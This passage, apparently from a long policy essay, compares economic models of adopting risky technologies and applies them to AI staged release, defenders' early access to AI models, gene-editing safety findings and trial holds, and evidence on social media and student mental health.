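In the example this is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. (Gans's 2024 draft prints the denominator as d − δb, which would give 0.61, but the draft's own payoff expression leads to the plus sign.)

The planner should therefore sometimes adopt a technology despite an expected first-period loss, because using it reveals whether it is harmful. If the probability of harm is 0.3, full adoption has an expected first-period loss of 0.2. But there is a 70 per cent chance of a second-period gain worth 0.9, which adds 0.63 and makes the expected net gain 0.43. Gans concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, and kept that view in the version published in 2025.

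### When adoption cannot be undone

The advice changes if society cannot reduce its use of AI once it has begun. The first-period payoff from a share x is still x(b − µd). In the second period, a planner who has found harm is stuck with x and loses x(d − b). A planner who has found none extends AI to everyone, provided the remaining risk is low enough. Adding up the possibilities gives

(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x)

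The first term is the planner's expected value from starting at x and then expanding whether or not a warning comes. The second is the value of learning. A warning comes with probability µx, and it saves the remaining 1 − x of society from adopting a harmful technology. Learning has no value if nobody uses AI at first, because no warning can come, or if everybody does, because a warning comes too late to save anyone.

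The best share balances the two terms. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

x = 1/2 + (b − µd) / (2δµ(d − b))

The formula gives full adoption only when µ is at or below b/((1 + δ)d − δb), which is 1/6.7 or about 0.15 in the example. At µ = 0.2 it gives 0.5 + 0.2/1.08, so about 69 per cent of society should use AI in the first period. At µ = 0.3 it gives 38 per cent, but the expected payoff there is −0.065, so the planner does better by never adopting, which yields zero. Some early use is worthwhile only up to a µ of about 0.286. The draft puts this limit at 0.33 because it omits the comparison with not adopting.

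| Probability that AI is harmful | First-period use without learning | With learning, if reversible | With learning, if irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| 0.20 | Everyone | Everyone | 69 per cent |
| 0.27 | Nobody | Everyone | 45 per cent |
| 0.30 | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |
| 0.40 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

A planner who puts the probability of harm at 0.3 would have everyone use the technology if adoption is reversible, and no one if it isn't. When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimistic planner, who puts the probability at 0.20, more careful, but makes a pessimistic one, who puts it at 0.27, more willing to adopt.

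These results depend heavily on the assumption that detection rises in proportion to use. For many harms it rises much faster. In the sleep headband example, examining 1 per cent of the eventual buyers would have given a 95 per cent chance of finding an injury. Suppose that use by 1 per cent of society would reveal a harmful AI system with the same reliability. If adoption is irreversible and the probability of harm is 0.3, starting with that 1 per cent and expanding only if no warning comes is worth about 0.58. That is better than never adopting, and even better than the 0.43 from full adoption when adoption is reversible.

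This is the argument for staged release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a similar policy from a different model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Their regulator either allows immediate release or requires a limited trial, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. They find that a tax equal to the expected harm works less well, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect.

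A small trial cannot reveal harms that arise only when most people use a technology, though, such as AI's effect on wages across an economy. For these harms, Gans's assumption may even overstate how much partial adoption reveals.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume the opposite, that any serious harms come to light at a rate that does not depend on how widely a technology is used. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a "disaster", the discovery that it has very harmful uses, after which some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Under this assumption, each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming, even if hardly anyone has adopted the technology.

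Learning by waiting then sacrifices little, and the best path is to adopt slowly at first and accelerate later, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage. The model's numerical example assumes a 20 per cent chance that the technology is harmful, in which case a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average and do damage worth one to five times a sector's output. It also assumes that half the sectors could not reverse adoption. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

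Those waiting times are so long partly because evidence arrives slowly. Under the same assumptions, 20 years without a disaster reduce the probability of one from 20 per cent to about 8, and another 20 reduce it to about 3. Acemoglu and Lensman offer the numbers as an illustration and acknowledge great uncertainty about the true values.

In one formal model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if its possible damage is large. Damage is assumed to grow with capability, so faster progress increases the possible damage. Faster progress also means that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so waiting a few years loses only a small share of them. When the possible damage is small, the result reverses and faster progress justifies faster adoption.

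Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax can slow adoption in every sector but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, so the most dangerous uses will still come first if they are also the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator who knows roughly which sectors have the greatest potential for harm can always improve on this outcome by barring those sectors from adopting until a set date and leaving the others free to choose.

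Gans calls their assumption "lab learning" and adds it to his own model to isolate the difference. The planner has a fixed chance of discovering harm in the first period, whatever share of society uses AI. This chance doesn't affect first-period use if adoption is reversible, since the information will arrive anyway, but it gives the planner a reason to wait if adoption is irreversible. With the numbers used above and a probability of harm of 0.2, waiting is better whenever the laboratory has more than about a 37 per cent chance of finding a real harm. When the probability of harm is 0.3, learning from use could not justify any irreversible adoption, but a laboratory with more than a 22 per cent chance of finding a real harm would make it worthwhile to wait and then adopt if the tests found nothing.

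Whether delay is wise therefore depends on whether people can discover a harm without widespread use. Acemoglu and Lensman think people can gradually recognise many misuses without it, though they accept that early adoption may also help. Gans thinks laboratory results apply in practice when conditions of use resemble those of the test, as with drugs and building materials. He trusts them less where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, a short test of AI in schools might show that it demotivates students but miss the value of personal tutoring over several years. A short test could also miss harms, because a new social media algorithm might seem harmless at first and change behaviour only later.

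Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the dispute, concludes that the case for a pause depends on learning during it. Gans's argument is strongest for harms such as misinformation and job losses. It is much weaker for the loss of control that the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* fear, because that harm might be irreversible and might begin before release.

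In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe if the knowledge gained reduces future risk by more than the risk people face during that month. If a lab's future work carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a month of safety research would remove 2 per cent of that risk, the pause saves about 0.2 percentage points. It is worthwhile if existing systems add less risk than that while the lab waits. If the lab learns nothing, the pause only prolongs exposure to those systems. The same test should apply to Anthropic's six-week delay, and the result depends on what its researchers learn by January.

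Developers usually learn both by expanding a technology and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines the two in one model. Expanding the technology produces information but risks an irreversible mistake, while waiting produces information but delays the gains. The regulator caps the technology's scale and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives from either source. This resembles a staged release with a limit that the developer does not control.

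### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

A regulator can require tests before release and still monitor the product afterwards. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, work out how strict each stage should be. In their model, a planner starts with a belief about how likely a product is to be good for society, and pays for tests that raise or lower that belief. The planner abandons the product if the belief falls to one threshold and releases it if the belief rises to another. Evidence continues to arrive after release, perhaps at a different speed, and the planner withdraws the product if the belief falls to a third threshold.

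Firms run the tests in practice, and their interests differ from the planner's. In this model a firm earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would release the product at once and never withdraw it. Henry and colleagues compare three remedies. Liability makes the firm pay for harm, withdrawal regulation lets an authority remove a product from the market, and authorisation lets the authority control release too.

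The best combination depends on how much of a good product's value goes to people other than the firm. If the firm captures all of it, making the firm pay for all the damage from a bad product gives it the same incentives as the planner. But a vaccine maker, for instance, earns only a fraction of what an effective vaccine is worth to society, so under full liability it would have too little reason to run tests and would withdraw the product too soon.

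For products with small outside benefits, the authority should therefore apply the planner's standards for approval and withdrawal, and use liability to discourage firms from experimenting too much. When the outside benefits are large, it should drop liability and relax both standards so that firms find it worthwhile to test the product. Henry and colleagues apply their model to COVID-19 vaccines and conclude that it supports earlier approval, more learning after release and legal protection for the makers, which several governments granted.

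A relaxed withdrawal standard means leaving a valuable product on sale until the evidence against it is quite strong. So a long delay in responding is sometimes the right policy, provided most of the benefit goes to the public.

Henry and colleagues also argue that existing regulation broadly fits their results. It relies mainly on liability for ordinary consumer goods, which have few outside benefits, and more on approval for drugs. Aircraft fall in between, with a fairly lenient approval process backed by the threat of large damages. This fit does not show that existing regulation is wise. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed despite the threat of liability. American regulators had certified the model after less than two years of tests, and had delegated many certification tasks to the industry since 2005.

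A second model by Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), makes a stronger case for liability. It has two competing versions of a technology, either of which may be harmful, and again assumes that people learn about harms mainly through use. Liability after release often does better than a ban before it, because firms take possible harm into account and remain free to develop whichever version proves better. Gans also finds a reason to put more research into the leading version, which may become so useful that its benefits outweigh even a harm discovered later. This is in tension with Collingridge's advice to keep alternatives open. Favouring the leading version may be efficient on average, but it also leaves society more dependent on a technology whose harms it does not yet understand.

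### Why a firm may not look for harms

Deploy-then-fix works faster if the developer, who knows the product best, looks for problems. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), ask whether regulation after release gives developers a reason to look. A firm in their model divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms. Investigating more raises the chance of discovering a harm but lowers the chance that the product succeeds. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. It may investigate, ban the product, or impose a fine if there is proof of harm.

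This regulator tends to be too cautious because it cares about consumers and gives no weight to profits. Figueroa and colleagues find that a legislature can correct this bias and make the regulator behave efficiently by setting the fines, the investigation budget and the power to ban without proof. They then show that a firm facing a regulator that behaves efficiently would spend nothing on looking for harms.

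Suppose the product would earn the firm 10. If the expected harm is moderate, an efficient regulator allows the product while the harm remains unknown. The firm keeps the 10 if it finds nothing, but pays a fine if it discovers a harm. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone establishes how harmful it is. Evidence could avert the ban, but the efficient fine would then take the whole profit, so the firm earns nothing either way. Investigating also diverts resources, which reduces the firm's chance of success.

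To make the firm look for evidence, the law has to accept some worse decisions by the regulator. It could cap the fine at 6, say, so that a firm whose evidence averts a ban keeps 4. Or it could allow bans without proof even for moderate expected harms, which would make ignorance risky for the firm. The second option is a limited form of strong precaution. The argument for it is that the threat of a ban makes the firm produce information that nobody else can produce as cheaply, so the ban itself need not be a good decision.

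Figueroa and colleagues also use the model to consider who should investigate harms. They give regulators the main responsibility for aircraft, where methods of assessing harm are well established and firms cannot easily spare engineers. They give it to firms for digital platforms, where outsiders find the harms hard to assess and firms can spare the resources. The answer is less clear for gene editing, because expertise is scarce among both regulators and firms. Competition makes each firm investigate less, but several firms together may still investigate more than a monopolist would.

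Their result assumes that fines, bans and official investigations are the only incentives. A company may also look for harms to protect its reputation, keep its staff or avoid building a product it will later have to abandon. Still, the argument explains why a lab's promise to learn from deployment is more credible if the lab loses less by discovering a problem than by overlooking it.

### Giving defenders a head start

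A developer can also decide who gets a technology first. This matters in cybersecurity, where the same AI model can help a software company find and repair a flaw or help a criminal exploit it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this choice as a game in which the lab moves first. The lab can release a new AI model to everyone, withhold it, or give it to defenders for a period before releasing it publicly. A defender then races to repair the same flaws that an attacker is trying to exploit.

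The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, either independently or by studying the patch, and write a working exploit. Each attempt at a step takes one week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model available. Landolt and colleagues obtained these probabilities from a panel of five simulated security experts, all run on GPT-5.1, who rated successive AI models using published test results.

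At the panel's rates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker takes about 7 weeks on average to find a flaw and write an exploit. A defender takes about 10 weeks to ship a patch, which needs another 9 weeks to reach every user. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker's average time rises to about 12 weeks, and the patch tends to ship before the exploit is ready.

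Landolt and colleagues find that giving both sides a better model does little for the defender. When both sides always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly changes the defender's losses. Giving defenders early access brings the frequency back to 0.27. The best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, and early access remains the lab's best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations, depending on the pair of models. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla reported using it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser before the public release.

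The length of the head start is much less certain than the case for having one. It depends on the cost of delay to the lab, which Landolt and colleagues had to assume, and on language models' estimates of what other language models can do. Their model also leaves out competing labs, although a rival's release of a similar model could end the defenders' advantage at any time. The lab in their model already knows which danger it is guarding against. Early access gives defenders time to repair flaws, but a small group of security specialists may not discover harms that arise among ordinary users.

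### Late harms, hidden warnings and failed fixes

Gans's argument for early use assumes that full adoption reveals any harm by the end of the first period, but many harms take longer to appear. Suppose that when a harmful technology is fully adopted, the harm appears by then in only half of cases, and society keeps using the technology in the other half. In the reversible example, full adoption is then worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below about 0.30, rather than 0.39. If the harm can never appear in time, the threshold falls to 0.25, the same as for a planner who cannot learn at all.

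A firm that conceals half the warnings affects the planner in the same way as a harm that appears late half the time, so it matters what social media companies knew before the public did. The model by Figueroa and colleagues does not cover concealment, because the firm chooses only how hard to look and anything it discovers automatically becomes public. A real firm may investigate thoroughly, keep the results to itself and continue selling the product. Others then learn very little from early use, even though the company learns a great deal.

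In *Breaking Bad News*, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Board (2026) find that full disclosure is best for everyone when people learn only by observing harm to those around them. This holds even though people who hear about a harm early will avoid the product, which leaves later users with fewer experiences to learn from.

A warning is also of little use if the correction fails, for example if a recall of driverless cars does not fix the fault. If corrections work only half the time and society is otherwise stuck with the harm, full adoption in Gans's example is again better than no adoption only when the risk of harm is below about 0.30. If late warnings and failed corrections each occur half the time, the threshold is 0.27. Learning from use then justifies hardly any extra risk.

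The models also tend to treat correction as instantaneous. Gans's planner stops using a harmful technology as soon as the second period begins. Figueroa and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that a product does no harm while the regulator investigates it. In the headband example, by contrast, most injuries happened during the response lag. Leaving out this lag makes deploy-then-fix look safer than it is, especially for products whose use is growing quickly.

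Other omissions make caution look better than it is. In Gans's model, a warning of harm is always correct, so the planner never abandons a safe technology because of a false alarm. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner loses no information by waiting, although a technology that few people use may also attract few researchers. A single planner also cannot free-ride, but Gans points out that a country that holds back can learn from countries that go ahead, which leaves each country with too little reason to go ahead itself.

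## Gene editing in the laboratory and in clinical trials

Gans and Acemoglu disagree about whether people can discover a technology's harms before it is widely used. With gene editing they often can, because scientists can alter the DNA of cells in a dish, or of embryos that nobody will implant, and look for damage. The risk in medical use depends on which cells are edited. Somatic gene editing changes DNA in a patient's body cells, which the patient's children do not inherit. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so mistakes can pass to later generations.

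### How cutting and base editing work

The most widely used editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, uses a strand of guide RNA to lead an enzyme called Cas9 to a chosen stretch of DNA, where Cas9 cuts both strands. About 20 letters of the guide RNA match that stretch. The cell then rejoins the cut ends, often dropping or adding a few letters, which is usually enough to disable a gene. If scientists also supply a DNA template, the cell may copy it into the gap, which lets them correct a gene instead.

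Base editing avoids cutting both strands of DNA. *Building CRISPR-Based Gene-Editing Platforms for Personalized Medicine* explains that a base editor usually joins a weakened Cas9, which nicks only one strand, to a second enzyme that converts one DNA letter into another. An adenine base editor, for example, turns an A-T pair into a G-C pair.

With either method, the guide may attach to a site that resembles the target and cause an off-target change. A base editor may also convert other copies of the same letter near the intended one. After a cut through both DNA strands, the cell may lose thousands of letters around the site, or fail to rejoin the ends and lose part or all of the chromosome when it divides. An edited embryo may also be mosaic, meaning that only some cells carry the edit or that different cells carry different edits, so a clinic that tests a few cells cannot tell what the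 rest contain.

### Deletions that the usual test missed

For several years, most laboratories checked their edits by copying a short stretch of DNA around the cut and reading it. The copying reaction needs an intact starting point on each side of the cut. If a deletion removes either one, the damaged DNA is not copied, and the results understate the damage.

For *Repair of double-strand breaks induced by CRISPR–Cas9 leads to large deletions*, Kosicki, Tomberg and Bradley (2018) copied much longer stretches of DNA, in some cases over 5,000 letters. They cut the DNA of mouse embryonic stem cells, mouse bone marrow cells and a line of human retinal cells. Most of the resulting changes were small, but according to *Collateral damage and CRISPR genome editing*, up to 20 per cent were deletions of more than 250 letters or complex rearrangements, some of which extended several thousand letters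 from the cut.

One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre suspected that the delivery method had affected the results. In most of the experiments, the editing tool entered the cells on a mobile piece of DNA that can itself disturb the genome. Kosicki and colleagues had checked for this by delivering the ready-made protein instead, and got similar results.

Scientists had some reason to be wary of such warnings. An earlier paper had reported widespread off-target changes in edited mice, but its design turned out to be flawed and the journal retracted it, as Teboul and Greenfield (2018) recount in *CRISPR-Cas9-Mediated Mutagenesis*. They considered the new study different because its method was robust. The earlier paper, published in May 2017 and retracted ten months later, caused a good deal of alarm, but trials of gene editing went on.

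The warning about large deletions was sound, but it was published on 16 July 2018, five and a half years after biologists first reported using CRISPR in human cells in January 2013. The journal had received the manuscript on 6 June 2017, so review and revision account for 13 months of the delay. Researchers found this harm in the laboratory before any regulator had approved a CRISPR treatment for sale, but after doctors in Chengdu had treated the first patient, who had lung cancer, with CRISPR-edited immune cells in October 2016.

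### Chromosome loss in embryos

Embryos are worse than most cells at repairing a cut through both strands of DNA. *Allele-Specific Chromosome Removal after Cas9 Cleavage in Human Embryos* (2020), from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University, tested CRISPR on a blindness-causing mutation in the gene *EYS*. Cas9 cut only the father's chromosome, which was the only one with the mutation. Some embryos then had a readable gene, but about half lost part or all of that chromosome.

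This kind of damage can make an embryo appear cured, because if the chromosome with the mutation disappears, a test finds only the mother's healthy version of the gene. Columbia University suggested that this might explain a celebrated 2017 report that scientists had corrected a mutation causing heart disease. Egli doubted that anyone would have tried to edit an embryo for a pregnancy if his findings had been available two years earlier. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui had done so in 2018, as Tangermann (2026) recalls in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*.

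A second group cut a different gene, on chromosome 6, and found abnormalities of that chromosome in 8 of 25 samples, according to the review *CRISPR-Cas and Its Wide-Ranging Applications*.

The main dispute is over how much these tests exaggerate the losses. A single cell contains so little DNA that a laboratory has to copy the whole genome before reading it, and the copying sometimes misses one of the two versions of a gene. *Limitations of gene editing assessments in human preimplantation embryos*, from the Oregon university where the 2017 heart study was done, reports that in unedited cells, an average of 26.6 per cent of the sites known to have two versions appeared to have only one. To get more DNA, the Oregon team grew stem cells from edited embryos. They still found large deletions, but losses of one version were less common.

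That criticism is fair for any test that reads a single site, but it applies less to the later study *Asymmetric attrition and secondary chromosome destabilization after double-strand breaks*, in which Turocy, Jerabek and colleagues (2026) read more than 800,000 sites in each cell. Copying errors should be scattered across the genome, whereas many of the losses ran continuously from the cut to the end of the chromosome. Tests on stem cells may also understate the damage, because cells that have lost a chromosome often die before anyone can grow a line from them.

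Turocy and colleagues injected Cas9 into 30 fertilised eggs, of which 29 survived, aiming it at chromosome 16, the X chromosome or both. They could identify 288 outcomes in 109 cells. Of these, 49 per cent were small insertions or deletions, 5 per cent were unchanged DNA, and 45 per cent were losses or gains of all or part of the targeted chromosome. Of the 27 embryos in the final count, 24 had such a loss in at least one cell. The figures may not apply to every gene, since these cuts were close to the centromere, the part of a chromosome that the cell pulls on when it divides. Some of the whole-chromosome losses may have been natural, since natural losses look the same as those caused by a cut.

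### Base editing in embryos

In a preprint of 1 June 2026, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Egli's group (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues) asked whether a base editor would spare embryos this damage. They targeted *PCSK9*, a gene that affects cholesterol, and a pair of genes for fetal haemoglobin, where a particular change relieves sickle cell disease. Earlier researchers had studied both targets in body cells.

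When the team injected the base editor as a protein, 47 of 77 cells from 13 embryos had the intended change in both copies of *PCSK9*, 18 had it in one copy, and 12 had no change. For comparison, the team also cut the same sites with ordinary Cas9. More than a third of the attempts to copy the target DNA from those cells failed, which suggests missing or broken chromosomes, and two more attempts revealed large deletions. All 124 samples tested at *PCSK9* after base editing gave a normal result.

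Mosaicism remained a problem, affecting seven of the nine embryos in which the researchers could compare single cells at the four-cell stage or later. With the guide for the haemoglobin genes, the editor also changed DNA at 11 of 14 suspected off-target sites, including about 37 per cent of the DNA sequenced at the worst site. Cas9 cut some sites that differed from the guide by four letters, although prediction software commonly ignores sites with more than three differences. The *PCSK9* guide was far more accurate, with one detectable off-target site that was edited less than 1 per cent of the time, so a safety result for one guide is little help in judging another.

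The form in which the editor was delivered also mattered. None of the 19 embryos that received it as RNA developed beyond the first few cell divisions, whereas 8 of the 25 that received it as protein reached a later stage. In *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, mouse embryos had developed normally after receiving a related base editor as RNA. The two teams used different editors and delivery methods, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that animal tests could have missed the problem.

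ISCT, a professional society that has joined a call for a 10-year moratorium on heritable editing, listed a June headline that read "Base editing in human embryos fixes some mutations and creates others". The editing did create mutations, but "fixes some mutations" is misleading because the embryos were healthy and had no disease mutation to fix.

The finding that base editing left chromosomes intact was revised 100 days later, when *Nature* published the study on 9 September. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that base editing did cause large deletions, though much less often than Cas9. This should not have been a great surprise, because finding no deletions in 124 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4 per cent, and that upper limit is higher when many of the cells come from the same embryo. Egli concluded that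 clinics cannot yet use the technique safely.

Most couples lose little by waiting for embryo editing, because they can have several embryos made by IVF and choose one without the disease mutation. Jerabek and colleagues point out that selection often fails to produce a birth, and that editing might one day increase the number of embryos available. Editing could most help people who cannot have a healthy child by selection alone.

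### Why trials proceed in small steps

Laboratory work cannot show how a whole patient will react to gene editing, so doctors need volunteers. The current rules for protecting volunteers were heavily influenced by a death in a trial of gene therapy, an older technique that adds a working gene instead of editing the faulty one.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disorder in which ammonia builds up in the blood. He controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. On 13 September 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania infused his liver with a modified cold virus carrying the gene he lacked. His immune system reacted violently, and he died on 17 September.

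The trial already had a cautious design. Its 18 participants joined in six groups, each given a higher dose than the one before, and Gelsinger was in the last. But inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported that earlier participants had suffered liver reactions severe enough to require a halt under the trial's own rules. The researchers had not promptly told the agency about these reactions. They had treated Gelsinger even though his ammonia level exceeded the trial's limit, and their consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar virus. The institute's director also held a stake in a company with rights to its discoveries.

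On 21 January 2000 the FDA halted all the institute's human trials. The National Institutes of Health asked other researchers using the same kind of virus to report past problems. They reported 691 serious events, only 39 of which they had reported promptly. Many of these patients were very ill, so the treatment may have caused few of the events, but nobody could have spotted a pattern without the reports.

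American rules now require doctors to tell the trial's sponsor about a serious event immediately. If the sponsor suspects that the treatment caused an unexpected serious reaction, it must inform the FDA within 15 days, or within 7 if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. In the first trial of a new treatment, doctors normally start with a dose well below the one they expect to work, and often wait days or weeks between patients.

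The protocol usually lists events that stop the trial automatically, so that nobody with a stake in the result has to decide under pressure. In larger trials, an independent board of doctors and statisticians reviews the results as they accumulate and can see who received the real treatment, which the sponsor may not know. The FDA can also impose a clinical hold, an order that stops a trial until the sponsor has answered a safety question. The agency must explain the hold in writing within 30 days, and it has 30 days to respond once the sponsor has addressed every point.

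Regulators can put a trial on hold before anyone is exposed to the treatment. In May 2018 the FDA stopped CRISPR Therapeutics and Vertex from starting an American trial of a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease until they answered its questions. It let them proceed that October and approved the treatment in December 2023. The hold delayed the treatment for patients by about four months.

An approved trial is a staged release that a regulator and an ethics committee must first agree to, so it does not fit neatly into either the consensus-first or the deploy-then-fix approach.

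### Leukaemias that took years to appear

Small steps work less well if a harm appears long after treatment. In March 1999, doctors in Paris began treating boys born with a severe immune deficiency that usually kills in infancy without a bone marrow transplant. They took blood-forming cells from each boy, used a virus to insert a working gene, and returned the cells. Nine of the ten boys gained a functioning immune system, and many people considered the trial gene therapy's first real success.

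In the summer of 2002, about two and a half years after treatment, one of the boys developed leukaemia. The virus had inserted itself near a gene that promotes the growth of blood cells and had switched it on. The doctors halted the trial that autumn. On 14 January 2003, after a second case, the FDA suspended some 30 American trials that used similar viruses in blood-forming cells. In all, four of the Paris boys and one of ten patients in a similar London trial developed leukaemia between two and six years after treatment, and one of them died.

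A conventional drug trial lasting a few months would have missed even a risk as high as one in four, and spacing the patients a few weeks apart could not have helped. To protect the later boys, the doctors would have had to treat a few and wait about three years before continuing. Many of the infants who needed treatment in the meantime had no well-matched donor, and transplants from other donors failed more often, so the delay could easily have led to deaths too.

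Researchers then redesigned the virus, removing the sequences that had switched on the neighbouring gene. In 2014 they reported on nine boys who had received the new version. None had leukaemia, but the longest follow-up was just over three years, and some of the earlier leukaemias had taken longer than that to appear. The better evidence of safety at that point came from the boys' cells, where the new virus had inserted itself near cancer-linked genes less often than the old one had.

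### The liver reactions in Intellia's trial

Intellia Therapeutics, an American company, makes nex-z, a treatment that uses CRISPR inside the body. An infusion carries the editing tool to the liver, where it disables the gene for transthyretin, a protein that can form deposits in the heart and nerves. The company treated its first patient in November 2020 and raised the dose in steps. By October 2025 it was running two large trials, MAGNITUDE for patients with heart disease and MAGNITUDE-2 for patients with nerve damage.

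One MAGNITUDE patient received nex-z on 30 September 2025. On 24 October, doctors reported liver enzymes at grade 4, the most severe level short of death, and raised bilirubin, a sign that the liver was not working properly. These results met the trial's criteria for a pause. Intellia Therapeutics (2025) announced on 27 October that it had stopped dosing and enrolment in both trials. CGTLive (2025) reported that the FDA imposed clinical holds on 29 October and that the patient died on the night of 5 November. The treating doctor told the company that other illnesses complicated the case, so it is uncertain how far nex-z was responsible.

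Counting from 24 October, the response took three days. But BioWorld called this the second liver case, after similar news in May. If the May case was already a credible warning, the response took about five months, and the patient who died received the treatment during that time. A defence of continuing after May is that one abnormal blood test among hundreds of seriously ill people was weak evidence until the second case made it much more informative, and that a trial that stopped for every such result would rarely finish.

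The FDA lifted the hold on MAGNITUDE-2 in January 2026, about three months after imposing it, but at that point kept the hold on the larger heart trial. The company's other work continued. By August, Intellia Therapeutics (2026) had published positive late-stage results for a related drug for a hereditary swelling disorder and was preparing for the FDA's review. In 2003, by contrast, two cases of leukaemia in Paris had halted trials of many different treatments.

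| | Pennsylvania liver trial | Paris immune deficiency trial | Intellia's nex-z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exposure | 1997 | March 1999 | November 2020 |
| First credible warning | Before September 1999: severe liver reactions in earlier participants | Summer 2002: first leukaemia | May 2025: first severe liver case made public |
| Acknowledgement | September 1999, after the death | Autumn 2002 | May 2025 |
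| Correction | September 1999: trial stopped | Autumn 2002: trial stopped | October 2025: dosing paused |
| Patients treated by then | 18 | 10 | More than 450 |
| Verified correction | None: the trial never resumed | 2014, provisionally: redesigned virus | None by January 2026 |

The liver reactions in Intellia's trials appeared within weeks, unlike the leukaemias, but they were rare. AABB's *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Gene Therapy Trials Following Patient Hospitalization* (2025) gives the company's estimate that 450 people had received nex-z. If the true risk of a fatal reaction is 1 in 450, there would have been only about a 6 per cent chance of one in a first trial of 30 patients. The risk is still very uncertain, because one death in 450 patients is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 80. Many early trials have had ten patients and no deaths, a result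 that does not rule out a risk of death as high as 1 in 4.

A pause also does nothing for people already treated, because doctors can't reverse an edit to a patient's liver cells the way they can stop prescribing a pill. The FDA therefore recommends following patients for up to 15 years after gene editing. No developer could wait that long between groups of patients, so by the time a late harm appears, hundreds or thousands of people may already carry the same edit.

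## Experiments on the effects of social media

Depression is common among young people whether or not they use social media, so no single case can show that a platform caused it. By contrast, when a patient's liver fails within weeks of an infusion, doctors have good reason to suspect the treatment, because such failures are rare. To detect harm from social media, researchers have to compare users with similar people who do not use it. By the time they did this on a large scale, social media companies had billions of users.

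Population statistics gave reason for concern about social media but could not show that it caused depression. The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 per cent between 2008 and 2018. The share of American adults on social media grew from 5 per cent in 2005 to 79 per cent in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022). But much else changed in those years, and surveys that link heavy use to low mood do not show which causes the other, since unhappy people may spend more time online.

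### Facebook's launch at American colleges

Some of the best evidence comes from Facebook's staggered early rollout. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted American colleges a few at a time, partly because it had too few servers and its founders wanted it to seem exclusive. Students needed an email address from an admitted college to join, so for a while only some colleges had Facebook.

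Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey that ran from 2000 to 2008. They compared changes over time at colleges that had Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. For example, if the share of students with symptoms of depression rose by 3 percentage points at a college in its first year with Facebook, and by 2 points over the same year at a college still without it, they would attribute the extra point to Facebook.

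This assumes that students at both colleges would otherwise have changed in the same way. The colleges that got Facebook first were more selective and their students already reported worse mental health, so the assumption needed checking. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that the groups' trends differed before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college, surveyed at the same time, who had been given access for different periods, and found that the effect grew with longer exposure.

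Overall, Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ. For men's heights it is about 7 cm, so a change of this size is like making every man 6 mm shorter. Nobody would notice the difference in any one man, but if a quarter of men had been too short to reach a shelf, about 28 per cent would now be too short. When Braghieri and colleagues converted the effect to a clinical questionnaire, depression rose from 25 to 27 per cent of students, or 200 more cases in a university of 10,000. The effect on mental health is about 22 per cent as large as that of losing a job.

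Facebook did the most harm to students whose age, sex and other fixed traits put them most at risk of mental illness, and more of them reported being diagnosed with depression, having therapy or taking antidepressants. The harm was also greater among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those who lived off campus or belonged to no fraternity or sorority. Students also came to believe that their peers drank more. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that Facebook did harm mainly by encouraging unfavourable comparisons with peers.

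The survey did not record which students used Facebook, but about 85 per cent of students at connected colleges had a profile by September 2005. More seriously, the site in 2004 had profiles and friend lists but no content feed and no general photo sharing, as a critic stressed in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). The study is strong evidence about that early version of Facebook, which no longer exists. Later features may have made the harm worse, or users may have learned to cope.

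### Paying people to leave

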